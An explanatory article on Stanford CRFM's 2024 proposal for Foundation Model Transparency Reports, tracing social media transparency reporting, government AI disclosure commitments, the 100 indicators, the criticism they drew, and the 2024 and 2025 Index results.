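# Foundation Model Transparency Reports: Stanford CRFM's 2024 proposal and what followed

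## Transparency reporting before the proposal, 2010 to 2023

A Foundation Model Transparency Report is a public document in which an AI company answers 100 fixed questions about how it built a foundation model, what the model can do and how people use it. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed the report format in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* in February 2024 and urged developers to publish such reports regularly.

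"Foundation Model Transparency Reports", by eight authors at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, based its proposal on the transparency reports that social media and telecommunications companies had published since 2010.

### What a social media transparency report contains

In this older sense, a transparency report is a recurring set of statistics on how a platform handles its users' data and content. The Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA) lists four categories that companies commonly disclose. Legal information requests come from governments, police and other third parties who want data about a user, usually for an investigation. Legal takedown requests are demands to remove material under local law. Intellectual property enforcement covers complaints about copyright and trademarks. Policy enforcement covers content the company removed for breaking its own rules, for example on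 hate speech.

Companies often report the number of government requests per country, the share they complied with and the number of accounts affected. They also usually report removal rates under their own rules over time, by country and type of violation. They publish aggregate figures because details of single cases could expose the users involved.

### Spread and decline

Google began the practice in April 2010, when its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced an online tool in *Greater transparency around government* (2010). The tool showed how many requests for user data or content removal the company had received from each country. The first figures covered July to December 2009, and Google planned to update them every six months. Drummond's stated reason was that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship".

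That September Google launched a broader set of tools under the name Transparency Report, which also showed where governments were blocking its services. Bommasani and colleagues cite over 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions in Google's 2010 figures. That number must exclude requests for user data, because the United States alone made 4,287 of those in the first half of 2010, according to Netimperative's *Google censorship tools reveals Govt. attempts to block data* (2010). Brazil made 398 removal requests, covering more than 19,000 items. Bommasani and colleagues report that Google complied with 68 of the 398, but Netimperative gives the rate of full or partial compliance as 67.6 percent, so the 68 looks like a percentage with the sign left off. China does not appear in the figures because, Google explained, Chinese officials regard censorship demands as state secrets.

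For three years only a few companies followed, among them LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter. In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the surveillance practices of the US National Security Agency, and customers began to distrust how American companies handled their data. Within a year almost all the major online services were publishing detailed reports on government demands, and phone and cable companies were doing so for the first time, according to *Case Study #3* by New America, a Washington think tank. Each company that started reporting put pressure on its competitors, as did "Who Has Your Back?", a scorecard in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had since 2011 rated companies partly on whether they published a report.

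Access Now, another digital rights group, keeps an index of these reports. It counted 6 reporting companies in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. According to its *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025), the index at first included only companies that published data on government requests, so the early counts mostly reflect that kind of report.

Figures on how companies enforced their own terms of service came later. No company released any until the online marketplace Etsy published its first report in July 2015. Twitter added some to its reports in February 2016. Content moderation has since taken up more of companies' reports, as Lawfare, a site on law and national security, also notes.

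After 2021, far fewer major platforms began voluntary reporting. The best-documented retreat is by X, formerly Twitter, which published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, according to Global Voices Advox's *A decade of digital rights* (2025). Access Now found that when X released a report in September 2024, it also took down its old ones, which went back to 2011. But Access Now also lists new reports from companies in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, written in 2026, still describes reporting as standard in the industry.

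### What critics found wrong with the reports

Bommasani and colleagues collect several complaints about social media transparency reports. Companies decide for themselves what to measure and how, so they can report what flatters them and omit the rest. Critics have called the result ethics-washing, meaning marketing presented as disclosure.

Even honest figures are hard to compare because most of the metrics depend on assumptions that readers cannot see. Two platforms that report their number of users may remove duplicate accounts differently or define "user" differently. New America had already noticed that companies' counting methods differed too much for anyone to combine their data. Its Open Technology Institute and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote a model reporting format, and Twitter revised its reports to follow the suggestions. More recently, Aleksandra Urman of the University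 of Zurich and Mykola Makhortykh of the University of Bern compared reports across platforms. Fast Company Middle East summed up their analysis by saying that transparency reports "aren't all that transparent".

Outsiders also usually cannot check the figures, because platforms rarely give them enough access. Reporting is expensive, since a company has to build internal measurement systems and maintain them across many jurisdictions. Some critics wonder whether the money would do more good if companies spent it on reducing harms directly.

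A fixed list of questions would help with choosing metrics and, to a degree, with comparing reports, but it would not let anyone verify the answers and might well raise the cost of reporting.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union made transparency reports compulsory so that companies could not stop publishing them. Its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of the population) to publish a report twice a year. They must also assess their risks, publish audits, keep a public repository of advertisements and share data with outside researchers.

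Nineteen platforms filed reports in the first round. The reports covered the number of moderators by language, removal and error rates, and the median time a platform took to act on content that broke the law or its own policy. X reported more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. A company would be unlikely to volunteer such figures, and X disclosed them after it had let its voluntary reports lapse.

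The first round of reports still lacked a common format. The European Commission consulted on templates between December 2023 and January 2024, and in November 2024 it adopted an implementing regulation that prescribes them. The first reports using the templates were due in early 2026, so the EU reports are now far more standardized than the voluntary ones ever were.

A similar law would face greater legal obstacles in the United States because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. The Supreme Court has required the government to show that a disclosure rule fits a sufficiently important goal.

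### The call for AI companies to report

By 2023, AI developers had their own, looser tradition of documentation. They mainly used model cards, which are documents published with a model that describe its uses, limits and test results. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the 2018 paper that introduced them, offered a long series of open-ended questions, and developers have chosen which ones to answer. Meta's card for Llama 2, for instance, has most of the original headings but leaves several of the detailed questions unanswered.

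Some developers were also growing more secretive. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were more concerned with another gap. In an essay of 2023 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, they pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how many people asked chatbots for medical or legal advice, or how often the advice was wrong. Social media companies published figures on harmful content, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to do the same. For each category of harmful output, a company would have to

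- define the category and explain how it detects such output,
- report how often it occurred in the reporting period,
- describe how it enforces its terms of service, where the output broke them, and how well enforcement works,
- describe its safeguards, such as filters, and how well those work.

They were concerned about three kinds of harm. A user may set out to hurt someone, for example with a sexual deepfake. A user may rely on a wrong answer, such as one about their state's divorce law. Or the system may produce harmful content that nobody asked for, as when the avatar app Lensa turned women's selfies into nude images. They thought reports mattered most for general-purpose apps such as ChatGPT and for apps in high-risk fields like medicine and hiring. For open-source models, which people can run on their own machines, the cloud services that host them would have to report.

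Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that such reporting was feasible. A report needs only to state how often harmful answers occur, which a company can estimate from a small sample of conversations. Software can pick out the conversations that touch on medicine or mention living people, and human experts can then judge whether the answers were wrong or defamatory. This seems right for common failures, but a small sample is much less informative about rare ones, which include some of the worst harms.

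Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist because of cost, embarrassment, legal risk and the competitive value of usage data. They hoped that once people recognized the value of transparency, silence would damage a company's reputation more than bad numbers would. What happened at X gives that hope little support. They also wrote that lawmakers would have to require reports if companies did not volunteer them. The EU's draft AI Act at the time had about a dozen transparency measures for foundation models, none of them about usage.

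Both men are among the 2024 proposal's eight authors, and the proposal cites this essay for its advice on sampling.

### The White House and G7 promises

Governments had asked for AI transparency reports before the proposal appeared, and the G7 used that name for them. On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September.

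The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", words that the Center for Democracy and Technology quotes in CDT's *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025). The reports were to include

- the safety evaluations the company had run, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it could responsibly disclose them,
- significant limits in performance that bear on where people should use the model,
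- the model's effects on societal risks such as unfairness and bias,
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The promise covered only models released after it was made. For the July signatories, it was further limited to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best on the market without having to publish a report. The September signatories had a stricter test, which covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The promise was to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

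The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies and the EU, issued a voluntary code of conduct in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code is for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models. Its provisions on transparency reports resemble those in the White House commitments but add evaluations of risks to human rights. Companies had agreed to the White House commitments, but as of early 2024 none had signed up to the G7 code.

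Neither text specified which tests a company should run, which numbers it should publish or in what form. The same freedom had made social media reports hard to compare, and CDT was still complaining in 2025 that companies assessed the same risk by different technical methods. Soon after the July announcement, Harvard's Ash Center warned that even simple disclosure schemes rarely reduce public risks.

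The White House reports are also a different kind of report from the ones Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. Each is due when a company releases a model, before the public has used it, so it cannot include data on how often the model has misled or harmed anyone.

### The 2023 Index

In October 2023, a team led from Stanford measured how much ten developers disclosed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divides transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the amount of energy used to build the model. The 32 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model (such as data, labor and computing power), 33 cover the model itself, and the 35 "downstream" indicators cover its distribution, use and effects.

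The team scored each company on its flagship model, using only information the company had made public by September 15, 2023. Two researchers independently scored every indicator 0 or 1 and recorded the source and their reasons. The companies could then contest their scores. All ten replied, and eight disputed particular points.

The average was 37 out of 100.

| Compared with the average | Developers and models |
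|---|---|
| Well above | Meta (Llama 2), Hugging Face (BLOOMZ), OpenAI (GPT-4), Stability AI (Stable Diffusion 2) |
| Close | Google (PaLM 2), Anthropic (Claude 2), Cohere (Command) |
| Well below | AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2), Inflection (Inflection-1), Amazon (Titan Text) |

Meta scored highest, at 54, and Amazon lowest, at 12. Eight of the ten companies had signed the White House commitments by then, but they had already released the models in the table, so the commitments did not cover them.

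The three companies that let anyone download their models (Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI) averaged 53 percent on the upstream indicators, compared with 9 percent for the other seven. The gap was much smaller on the downstream indicators, where the averages were 49 and 43 percent. No company disclosed the copyright status of its training data, and none published any form of usage report, which Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for.

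A high score does not mean that a company behaves well. As Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company that admits to paying its data workers less than a living wage still gets the point for disclosing it. Each indicator counts for one point, so publishing a model license raises the score as much as disclosing those wages. The index's creators acknowledge that an index can oversimplify and that companies can game it.

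Still, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company, which suggests that companies can feasibly publish most of this information. Part of the problem was that the researchers had to look for it on company websites and in search results. They asked developers to put their answers to all the indicators in one place, so that, in Bommasani's words, "we only have to verify the information rather than search it out".

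## The February 2024 proposal and its comparison with six government policies

The February 2024 proposal turned the Index's questions into a form. Each developer would fill it in for one model or family of models and periodically publish updated answers.

### Six principles

Bommasani and colleagues drew six design principles from the record of social media reports. Good reports already followed three of them:

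- Centralization: the company puts its information in one predictable place.
- Structure: the report answers specific queries under set headings, so readers know what they will find there.
- Contextualization: the company explains what its figures mean, for example who counts as a "user" on its platform.

Social media reports generally lacked the other three:

- Independent specification: someone other than the company decides what goes into the report.
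- Standardization: all companies report the same items in the same form, so that readers can compare and combine them.
- Methodologies: the company states how it calculated each statistic.

### The 100 indicators

A fixed list of indicators provides independent specification and standardization. Collecting the answers in one document, under the Index's headings, provides centralization and structure. These headings divide the three groups of indicators into 23 subjects.

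| Group | Subject | Indicators | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Data | 10 | Size, sources, creators, choice of sources, curation, augmentation, filtering of harmful content, copyright status, licenses, personal information |
| Upstream | Data labor | 7 | Use of human labor; workers' employers, locations, wages, instructions and protections; outside partners |
| Upstream | Data access | 2 | Whether outsiders can search the data or obtain it directly |
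| Upstream | Compute | 7 | Computing power used, duration, hardware, hardware owner, energy, carbon emissions, wider environmental impact |
| Upstream | Methods | 4 | Stages of development, training objectives, core software, other dependencies |
| Upstream | Data safeguards | 2 | Steps to protect privacy and copyright |
| Model | Basics | 6 | Types of input and output, components, size, architecture, central documentation |
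| Model | Access | 3 | How outsiders get access, and whether they can query the model or obtain all of it |
| Model | Capabilities | 5 | Description, demonstration, evaluation, reproducibility of the evaluation, third-party evaluation |
| Model | Limitations | 3 | Description, demonstration, third-party evaluation |
| Model | Risks | 7 | Description, demonstration, evaluations of intentional and unintentional harm, reproducibility of each, third-party evaluation |
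| Model | Mitigations | 5 | Description, demonstration, evaluation, reproducibility of the evaluation, third-party evaluation |
| Model | Trustworthiness | 2 | Evaluation and its reproducibility |
| Model | Running costs | 2 | Time and computing power the model needs to produce output |
| Downstream | Distribution | 7 | Release decision, release process, channels, the developer's own products, detection of machine-generated content, license, terms of service |
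| Downstream | Usage policy | 5 | Permitted users, permitted uses, enforcement, reasons given to users, appeals |
| Downstream | Model behavior policy | 3 | Permitted behaviors, enforcement, fit with the usage policy |
| Downstream | User interface | 2 | Notice that the user is dealing with AI, disclaimers |
| Downstream | User data | 3 | Protection policy, permitted uses of the data, outsiders' access to usage data |
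| Downstream | Updates | 3 | Version numbering, change log, retirement of old versions |
| Downstream | Feedback | 3 | Feedback channel, summary of feedback, summary of government inquiries |
| Downstream | Impact | 7 | Monitoring, applications, market sectors, people affected, usage reports, geography, redress for harm |
| Downstream | Documentation | 2 | Central documentation and guidance on responsible use for those who build on the model |

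On several subjects, the questions get progressively harder. A developer can describe a risk in a sentence, but needs an example to demonstrate it and a test to evaluate it. For the evaluation to be reproducible, the developer must also publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test.

### Three illustrations of context and method

A list of questions does not ensure that companies explain their answers. Bommasani and colleagues instead illustrate contextualization and methodologies with three examples, one from each group of indicators.

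The upstream example is a study of the carbon footprint of BLOOM, an openly released language model, by Sasha Luccioni and two colleagues. They separated the emissions from manufacturing the equipment, training the model and deploying it. Their total also included emissions from the power used by idle machines and supporting infrastructure, which some other accounting methods leave out. They stated how they converted other greenhouse gases into tons of carbon dioxide and named the source of their figure for the carbon intensity of French electricity, on which the estimate depends.

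The example for models concerns MMLU, a standard test of language models. Google directly compared its Gemini model's score with GPT-4's, but it had prompted Gemini to reason step by step, while GPT-4 had received a standard prompt with five worked examples. The difference in scores therefore reflected the prompting as well as the models. Clémentine Fourrier and colleagues at Hugging Face also found that different software implementations of MMLU gave noticeably different scores and sometimes changed the ranking of models. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish the prompts and code they used.

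The downstream example concerns violations of a company's usage policy. A company can easily count the violations it detects, but not the ones it misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend estimating the total by random sampling, as social media companies do and as Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed for chatbots. Suppose a company detects 1,000 violations among a million conversations, and its reviewers then find five in a random sample of 1,000 conversations. That suggests about 5,000 violations in total, so the company would be missing four out of five. Because the estimate rests on only five cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,600 to 11,600. A useful report would therefore give the sample size as well as the result.

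These are good models, but they cover only a few of the 100 indicators. Two companies could both report their energy use but calculate it differently, which is the problem that made social media reports hard to compare. In the version published in October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues write that their reports specify "how and to what level of minimum specificity" developers should disclose information. The Index's scoring rules set a minimum level of detail for each indicator, but the proposal gives no method of calculation for most of them.

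### Blank fields and places of publication

Bommasani and colleagues expected companies to withhold some answers because the information would be costly to produce, expose them to lawsuits or help competitors. They proposed that companies keep those fields in the report, mark them as undisclosed and explain why where possible. Their example is OpenAI's explanation of why it withheld details of GPT-4. This rule makes omissions visible, though a company could still mark most fields as undisclosed.

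Bommasani and colleagues want a developer's report to appear on the platforms that distribute its model, as well as on the developer's own website. People use a social media service on the company's own site, but they often get foundation models elsewhere. Meta, for example, distributed Llama 2 through GitHub, Microsoft Azure, Hugging Face and other platforms. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that governments collect the reports in a single database, as the EU does with reports under the Digital Services Act.

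### What the proposal leaves open

Bommasani and colleagues call for "periodic" reports but set no interval, which could mean every quarter or every few years. They also do not require an audit, so readers would have to trust the company's answers, as they do with most social media companies' transparency reports.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss financial reporting in the United States, where publicly traded companies file quarterly and annual reports, as well as a separate notice when something sudden happens, such as a bankruptcy. A nonprofit board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, sets standards for auditing these reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite this history as a precedent for government intervention in opaque industries, but they do not include audits in their own format.

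The format also doesn't include a way to disclose accidents between reports. The US Food and Drug Administration collects doctors' and patients' reports of harmful drug reactions, and manufacturers must pass on any they receive. Bommasani and colleagues expect that AI will need a similar system alongside transparency reports.

"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" explicitly leaves the cost of reporting out of its analysis. It only encourages companies to discuss their costs openly, so that policymakers can weigh them against the benefits.

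### Comparison with model cards and datasheets

Datasheets, which document datasets, use the same kind of open-ended questions as model cards. For example, the original datasheet proposal has three questions about motivation: who created the dataset, why they created it and who paid for it. The transparency report has narrower questions and covers more of a model's history, from the wages of data workers to the countries where people use the model. Model cards and datasheets mainly serve AI researchers, whereas Bommasani and colleagues wanted the transparency report to help the public hold companies accountable.

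### The comparison with six policies

Bommasani and colleagues compared their indicators with six government policies as they stood on February 1, 2024. Three were voluntary: the White House commitments, the G7 code and a Canadian code of conduct from September 2023, which 22 organizations had endorsed. The other three were mandatory or would become so:

- The EU AI Act, on which negotiators had agreed in December 2023, has disclosure rules for providers of general-purpose AI models.
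- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to report to the government. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained on biological sequences.
- The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act was a bill that Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs.

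A requirement in a policy counted as a match for an indicator if it met three conditions:

1. It addressed the same issue as the indicator.
2. It applied to developers of foundation models.
3. It explicitly required them to be transparent or share information.

A single annotator judged each policy and leaned toward recording no match, because nobody yet knew how governments would interpret these texts. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two scorers used for the 2023 Index initially disagreed on 148 of 1,000 scores. A second annotator might well have changed some of the policies' totals.

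| Policy | Who receives the information | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public, firms, government | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US Foundation Model Transparency Act (bill) | Public | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 code | Public | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's code | Public, firms | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Public | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US Executive Order | Government | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

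Bommasani and colleagues give the average as 10 indicators per policy, and the October 2024 version repeats that figure. But the totals for the six policies add up to 83, for a mean of 13.8 and a median of 10.5. The 10 may be a rounded median. Either way, the typical policy covers only a small part of the list.

Of the 100 indicators, 43 appear in at least one of the six policies. All ten indicators on training data do, mostly because of the American bill. No policy includes any of the seven indicators on data labor, so none of these governments required or even asked developers to disclose what they pay the people who label their data. The policies also omit both indicators on access to the data.

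The most common requirements, each found in five of the six policies, are to describe a model's limitations, describe the measures against its risks and evaluate how people could misuse it. None of the six requires developers to test whether their safety measures work. Bommasani and colleagues call many of the requirements superficial and complain that governments do not specify how precise the answers must be.

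Some requirements also have no counterpart among the 100 indicators, so a company that completed the whole transparency report would still not meet them. Canada's code calls for a database of incidents that occur after a model's release. The EU AI Act requires the release date, the reasons for key design choices and the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

### Would one report reduce compliance costs?

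Bommasani and colleagues argue that a single report could reduce the cost of complying with several governments' rules, because a company would prepare each answer only once. Their data give this argument limited support.

A single report would save a company that follows all six policies up to 40 repeated answers, because the 83 matches cover only 43 different indicators. But half of the policies are voluntary. The other three, the EU AI Act, the executive order and the bill, have 55 matches on 41 indicators, so a report would save up to 14 repeated answers. Congress had not passed the bill, and without it, the EU AI Act and the executive order share only three indicators: the evaluation of intentional harm, the description of mitigations and the distribution channels.

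The company would have to answer 57 questions that are in none of the policies to save itself those few answers. A match also means only that a policy and an indicator concern the same issue, so an answer that satisfies the indicator may not satisfy the regulator, who may want more detail or want it in confidence. Reusing the answers would save some work for a company that has already decided to publish a full report, but if a company only wants to obey the law, the report would probably take more work than it saved.

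### EleutherAI's criticism of the indicators

The proposal reused the Index's indicators unchanged, although they had already drawn detailed criticism. On October 26, 2023, Lambert (2023) and three coauthors argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models, published the same critique on its blog and later revised it. The critics had a stake because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the Index, or belonged to institutions that had.

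The critics counted more than ten indicators that make no sense for a model that researchers release for anyone to download. Hugging Face cannot know how many people BLOOMZ affects or in which industries, and monitoring users to find out would violate their trust. BLOOMZ still lost points on such indicators. It also lost points for not disclosing information that its developers had in fact published, such as who owned the computers they used. The critics scored BLOOMZ at 87 percent, which they later revised to 85, while the highest score in the Index was Meta's 54.

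The critics also objected to the weighting. For many researchers, transparency means releasing the model and its training data so that others can check the developer's claims. Such a release directly earns only 3 of the 100 points, one for full access to the model and two for access to the data. GPT-4 received half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The critics expected large companies to hire staff to write documents for each item on the checklist, which small developers could not afford. They also rejected the idea that writing about possible harms makes a developer more transparent, comparing it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

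The Index's creators answered some of this in private correspondence, which EleutherAI quotes. They pointed out that a developer who releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can score on six indicators, including those on versions and change logs. EleutherAI replied that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points without releasing its weights. The creators also said a developer would get the points on user data by stating that it does not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for failing to deny something they obviously did not do.

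The creators do not appear to have published a direct reply, but their other writings address several of the points. Before the criticism appeared, they had acknowledged in AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023) that many indicators are easier for closed models to satisfy, but added that the developers of open models had scored higher anyway. In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain that they listed BLOOMZ under Hugging Face, which did not build it alone, so that they could follow a company over time. In the 2024 Index, Bommasani and colleagues argue that requiring explicit statements lets anyone repeat the scoring. They also report that several companies asked for a "Not Applicable" option, which the yes-or-no scoring did not allow.

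The same edition gives some support to the worry about checklists. Of its 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harm and only four had evaluated intentional harm.

The criticism applies less to the transparency report than to the Index. A report has no score, so the weighting matters less, and a developer can explain in the relevant field why a question does not apply. Bommasani and colleagues also responded in substance to the complaint that the Index treats transparency as an end in itself, by linking groups of indicators to particular uses. For example, information on data bears on copyright lawsuits, and information on labor helps workers organize. But a small research group would still have to work through 100 questions, many written with a commercial service in mind. And a company could answer nearly all of them while withholding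 the model and data that outsiders would need to check the answers.

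## From example entries to company reports, 2024 to 2026

Bommasani and colleagues filled in the form themselves from public information to show what a finished report might look like. No single developer had published enough, because most companies in the 2023 Index gave no information on more than half of the indicators. The example report therefore combines entries from nine developers, every company in that Index except Amazon, which scored lowest.

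"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" gives examples for the 82 indicators on which at least one company had scored a point. Each example comes from a company whose disclosure was among the best for that indicator, chosen partly to include a variety of companies. The other 18 indicators have no example. Several of these concern data labor, and several others concern how people use the models and the effects of that use.

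### The example entries

| Indicator | Developer and model | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | 176 billion parameters |
| Compute hardware | Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | 256 Nvidia A100 processors |
| Wages | Anthropic, Claude 2 | Payment by task plus "frequent bonuses" on Mechanical Turk; pay "significantly above the minimum wage in California" on Upwork |
| Retirement of old versions | Google, PaLM 2 | Each stable version stays available for six months after the next one comes out |
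| Permitted uses of user data | Cohere, Command | A reference to two company policies, on privacy and on data usage |

A customer could use Google's entry to plan. The entry on wages for workers whom Anthropic hired through two online marketplaces does not include the amount they were paid. Cohere's entry, like many others, only refers readers to other documents, so they still have to do the searching that a centralized report was supposed to make unnecessary.

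The entries on third-party evaluation are weaker still. The BLOOMZ entry on limitations notes that outsiders can test the model because anyone can download it, but lists no test that anyone has run. Cohere's entries on capabilities and risks do list an evaluator, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which also published the proposal.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that even these selected entries often lack context and that readers cannot tell whether an answer is complete. Some information about how companies enforce their usage policies became known only because researchers on the 2023 Index had triggered violations to see what would happen.

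### Two faulty entries

The entry for the energy used to train Meta's Llama 2 reads "1 * 10<sup>9</sup> mWh". A lowercase "m" stands for "milli", so the total would be one megawatt-hour. Readers can check this against two other entries for Llama 2, which give a development duration of 3.3 million hours and carbon emissions of 539 tons.

Since 3.3 million hours is about 377 years, the figure must be the running time of all the processors added together, although the entry does not explain this. Dividing the energy by those hours gives the average power that each processor drew:

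| Unit | Total energy | Average power per processor |
|---|---|---|
| Milliwatt-hours, as printed | 1 megawatt-hour | 0.3 watts |
| Watt-hours | 1,000 megawatt-hours | 300 watts |
| Megawatt-hours | 1 billion megawatt-hours | 300 megawatts |

Processors for training AI models draw hundreds of watts, so only watt-hours make sense. The emissions figure is also consistent with this unit, since 539 tons from 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) is about 0.54 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for a grid that relies heavily on fossil fuels. The entry should therefore read 10<sup>9</sup> Wh, or 1,000 MWh. Even with that correction, a reader would not know whether the total includes cooling and idle machines, a detail that the study of BLOOM's carbon footprint specified.

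The other faulty entry is about filtering harmful data. Bommasani and colleagues attribute it to BLOOMZ, a language model that, according to the same table, was trained on the text collections ROOTS and xP3. But the entry describes using a detector for sexual content to filter LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images. It almost certainly belongs to Stable Diffusion 2, the only image generator among the nine developers' models.

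A company writing about its own model would probably not confuse it with a competitor's, but it could easily get a unit wrong. Fixed headings did not prevent either mistake. Readers can correct the energy figure only because the table also gives the hours and emissions, and they need to know what LAION-5B is to notice that the filtering entry looks wrong.

### The May 2024 reports

For the second edition of the Index, published in May 2024, Bommasani and colleagues kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point. But they asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves. Of the 19 developers they asked, 14 submitted one. They began asking in December 2023 and received the reports in February 2024, the month the proposal appeared. Because the companies were answering a direct request, their participation does not show that they had adopted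 the proposal on their own.

Companies then contested their scores and added information over several weeks of emails and video calls. The researchers published a report for each developer once the company had approved it. They describe these as "rudimentary forms" of the transparency reports that the White House and the G7 had called for, and cite their 2024 proposal.

The description is fair, because outsiders chose the questions, every company answered the same ones under the same headings, and each company's answers are in one place. But the companies often still don't explain how they arrived at their figures. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported that it trained its Palmyra-X model on 1,024 processors for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 processor-hours. Running 1,024 processors for 74 days comes to about 1.8 million processor-hours, twice the reported total. Half the processors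 may have been idle on average, or one of the figures may be wrong. Writer also reported using 812 megawatt-hours of energy, which is about 890 watts per processor if the lower total is right and 450 if the higher one is.

The average score was 58, up from 37 in 2023. A joint entry by Hugging Face, ServiceNow and the research project BigCode scored highest, with 85, including all 32 upstream points.

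Much of the rise came from the new method. A company could now earn points for facts it had never published, because the Index would publish them. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 44.

The remaining seven points or so are also hard to interpret, because companies know where their own documents are and will find information that outside researchers missed, and because the group of companies had changed. Cohere, which had been close to the average in 2023, and Inflection, which had been well below it, declined to take part, while six new companies joined.

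Three developers submitted the same model in both years, so their scores better isolate the change in disclosure. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 for GPT-4. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn its detector of machine-written text because the detector was inaccurate.

Scores on data labor rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because more companies stated that they used no outside workers. Among the other 11 developers, the figure was 36 percent, and only Stability AI disclosed what it paid. Scores on data access fell from 20 to 7 percent. No company scored on four of the indicators about impact: the market sectors affected, the people affected, usage reports and the countries where people use the model.

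Companies gave the researchers several reasons for leaving questions unanswered. Some feared lawsuits over training data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others did not have the information, for example because a cloud provider ran the computers and had the data on their energy use. Lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before a large company could release anything. But some developers said they took part because customers had asked for the information, which suggests that customers can get companies to disclose things that researchers alone cannot.

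### The December 2025 Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but only seven submitted reports. The share that agreed fell from 74 percent in the previous edition to 30 percent. One company that refused said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company serving businesses. However, the three highest scorers all mainly serve businesses.

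The researchers wrote reports on six more companies from public sources. They also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude search for the same information. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that they had found on 8. People still had to check whether its findings were relevant. Stanford CRFM (2025) has put all 13 reports on one web page, a small version of the public database that the proposal suggested governments could create.

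| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
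| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

The average score in the 2025 Index was 40.69, truncated to 40 in the abstract and rounded to 41 on the Index's website. This was about 17 points below the 2024 average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the result as an industry-wide fall, though it mentions that the criteria had changed.

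Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A few became easier, with companies having to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data and getting credit for saying which other firm held the information.

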